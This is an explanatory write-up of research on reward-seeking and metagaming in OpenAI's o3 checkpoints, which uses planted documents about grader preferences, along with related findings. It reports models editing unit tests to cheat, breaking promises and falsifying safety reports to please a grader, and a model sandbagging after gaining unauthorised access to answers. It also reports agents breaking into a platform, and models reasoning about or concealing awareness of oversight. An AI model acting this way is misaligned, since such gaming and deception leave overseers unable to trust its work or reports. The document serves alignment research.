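1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores for double quotation marks. A second description has users preferring single ones.
2. A language model expands each description into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers.
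3. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets of documents. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with prompts that don't mention the planted preferences. The researchers count how often each copy uses double quotation marks.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users like. If they also described AI models obeying the grader, the trained copy might just imitate those models.

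Planting a preference for the grader alone would not work, because the model might infer that users want the same thing and change its code to please them. This happened in an early version. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. Setting the grader against someone else removes that explanation. If *R*(*G*ᶠ, *D*⁻ᶠ) is how often the model uses style *f* when the grader *G* wants it and the other party *D* wants the opposite, the gap is

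Δ = logit *R*(*G*ᶠ, *D*⁻ᶠ) − logit *R*(*G*⁻ᶠ, *D*ᶠ)

where logit *R* is log(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A copy that uses double quotes 90% of the time when the grader wants them, against 40% in the swapped world, gives a gap of 2.6. Logits prevent a style that is already nearly universal from hiding an effect, since a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 60%. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both parties or that it gives them equal weight.

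To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party for the grader and leadership models on all four coding tests. It identified users as the target of the third model on only one test, and pointed slightly to the grader on the other three. The researchers blame weak training of that model, and the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Even so, a change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence than the gap in one version alone.

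The method also distinguished original models from versions that Redwood Research, a separate safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On short Python problems, the shift in favour of the grader averaged 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it averaged 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The planted documents never mentioned the cheats, so the training seems to have taught the models more than how to edit unit tests.

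### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities and before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. Covering three style choices and both directions of each conflict took 36 trained copies per checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

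On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three rivals, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. The estimated probability that the average gap grew was almost exactly 1. That estimate accounts for chance variation in the models' answers but not for variation between training runs, and only one run was studied. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on longer programming exercises. In a set that combines coding with moral dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

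Using the wrong quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to finish a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but a supervisor would grant the necessary access only if the model promised never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. The other set swapped these priorities.

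| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time. The larger change therefore came from learning that its grader valued honesty. The copy that learned this mostly kept its word, even when leadership wanted the task finished, so a safety test of that copy alone would make the model look fairly honest. In a test where the model could falsify an airline's safety reports, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

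A simpler explanation is that later checkpoints are better at recalling the documents. They mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, even when it was the same length, and nearly all the mentions concerned the grader. The gap still grew when Højmark and colleagues kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check is weak. Better recall of the grader in particular may be part of reward-seeking, though better recall of everything in the documents would be a flaw in the measure.

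### When the model thinks about the test

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues tried this, and both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the effect did not grow consistently from the early checkpoint to the late one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 to 69 points, but its advantage over the leadership fell slightly, from 50 to 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

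The researchers think the most likely cause is *metagaming*. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines this as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A prompt that makes a model choose between a grader and users looks like a test of loyalty, and a model that notices may choose users because it thinks the tester wants that. Its code would then appear to put users first, even though the model wrote it to please the tester, a different grader from the one in the prompt.

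The result can be unstable, as it was for GPT-5.5. With the preferences in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. With one added line that labelled the task a "subtle bug", it favoured the other side by 9 and 5 points respectively. In one answer, it wrote that the stated preference might be a trap.

Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can reason at length about its grader and then ignore it, or follow a grader named in the prompt without considering who wrote the prompt. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to tell which is happening, because the model often considers several theories about the test before it acts.

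However, the case against the prompt method is partly circular. Højmark and colleagues reject it because it doesn't show the increase they expected, and they trust the document method partly because it does. Clear cases of an o3 checkpoint recognising the test and then defying the grader were rare. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in the prompt. The two methods may measure different things, since a model can respond weakly to information in its prompt, as small models do to scores, and strongly to what it learned in training.

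Planting beliefs through training could also fail if the model came to doubt them. In a scan of about 80,000 answers, Højmark and colleagues found one in which a model raised the possibility that the planted information was a red herring, but the scan could not detect doubts that a model left unstated.

### Reasoning about graders over training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the same o3 training run by reading the model's reasoning. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which the model said it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but broader reasoning about scoring and oversight increased on both kinds of test. In the falsified-reports test, this broader reasoning increased while the total reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully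 explain the increase. The model also adopted its own terms for whoever might be checking, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which makes such reasoning harder to search for.

More of this reasoning did not always mean worse behaviour. In a survey about the model's wish for power, its reasoning about oversight grew during training, but its rate of dishonest answers ended close to where it began. The later training before o3's release also had uneven effects:

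| Test | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the last test, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the released model became honest or stopped writing down what it thought about the grader. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

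The rise has not continued in all newer models. Forkast, a news site, reported in 2026 that Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could again mean less awareness or fewer mentions of it.

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests, include evidence from models' internal activity, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. A monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a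 transcript because it shows that the pattern affected what the model did.

A preview version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test's scorer worked.

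### An aim, a habit of compliance or an effect of the test

The late o3 checkpoint may have had a settled aim of satisfying graders. Højmark and colleagues' experiments support this fairly well, since the model's beliefs about the grader affected both its use of quotation marks and its promises, which a fixed reflex can't explain. The experiments don't show why the model would want approval, because their measure doesn't distinguish valuing reward for its own sake from valuing it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

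Alternatively, the model may habitually comply with anything it learns about grading, including from the planted documents, as if it were an instruction. One of the cheating models did call the planted preferences "instructions", though its prompt contained none about graders. But a general habit of compliance doesn't explain why the model increasingly puts the grader's wishes ahead of those of users and leadership.

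*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) tests compliance more directly. The prompt asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and an attached hint indicates that the other kind earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that this was unwanted and that people would review its reasoning, a threat it dismissed as a bluff. A model that simply obeyed the prompt would have ignored the hint, but a model trying to do what its developers want might still follow the hint if it decided that the hint revealed their real wishes. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes the model often making elaborate arguments that a forbidden action was intended all along.

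Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested, yet nostalgebraist uses Sol almost daily for programming and reports no cheating. nostalgebraist's post suggests that models pursue reward when a task looks graded and are otherwise much more helpful. One user's experience is weak evidence, and a researcher replying to the post says that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding work too. Apollo's experiments also point to an effect of test awareness, but in the opposite direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

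Most of these results would fit an aim that models pursue mainly in tasks that look graded. Højmark and colleagues claim only to measure reward-seeking on the kinds of task they tested. They varied both the grader's wishes and a cue that gets models thinking about the test, but only in the prompt version, where the stated conflict can itself reveal that the model is being tested. Adding such a cue to the experiments with planted beliefs would help separate the two explanations.

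### What this predicts for self-critique

The explanations imply different behavior when a model reviews its own work. Suppose someone asks a model to critique a program it wrote, which has one serious bug. A model with a settled aim would write whatever critique it thinks a grader would reward. If it believes graders like long lists of faults, it will pad the list, and if it believes they like confident work, it may leave out the bug. It would do this even when the request doesn't mention grading. Asking it to be honest would help only if it thought the grader rewarded honesty.

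A habit of compliance would be much easier to manage, because the critique would follow whatever criteria the user supplied. Asking the model to report only real bugs, and to say so if there are none, should largely work. The danger would be that the model would follow a bad rubric just as closely.

If the effect depends on the test, the same model would criticise its work differently on a benchmark than in ordinary use. Its measured rate of self-correction could then be higher or lower than its everyday rate, depending on what it believes the benchmark rewards.

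Højmark and colleagues' method could test these predictions, though they didn't apply it to critiques. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward harsh reviews while users prefer lenient ones, and another would learn the reverse. Both copies would then review their own programs, some with known bugs and some without. Some requests would look like a benchmark and others like ordinary work. Counting the bugs each copy missed or invented would show whether its new belief had changed its accuracy or only its tone.
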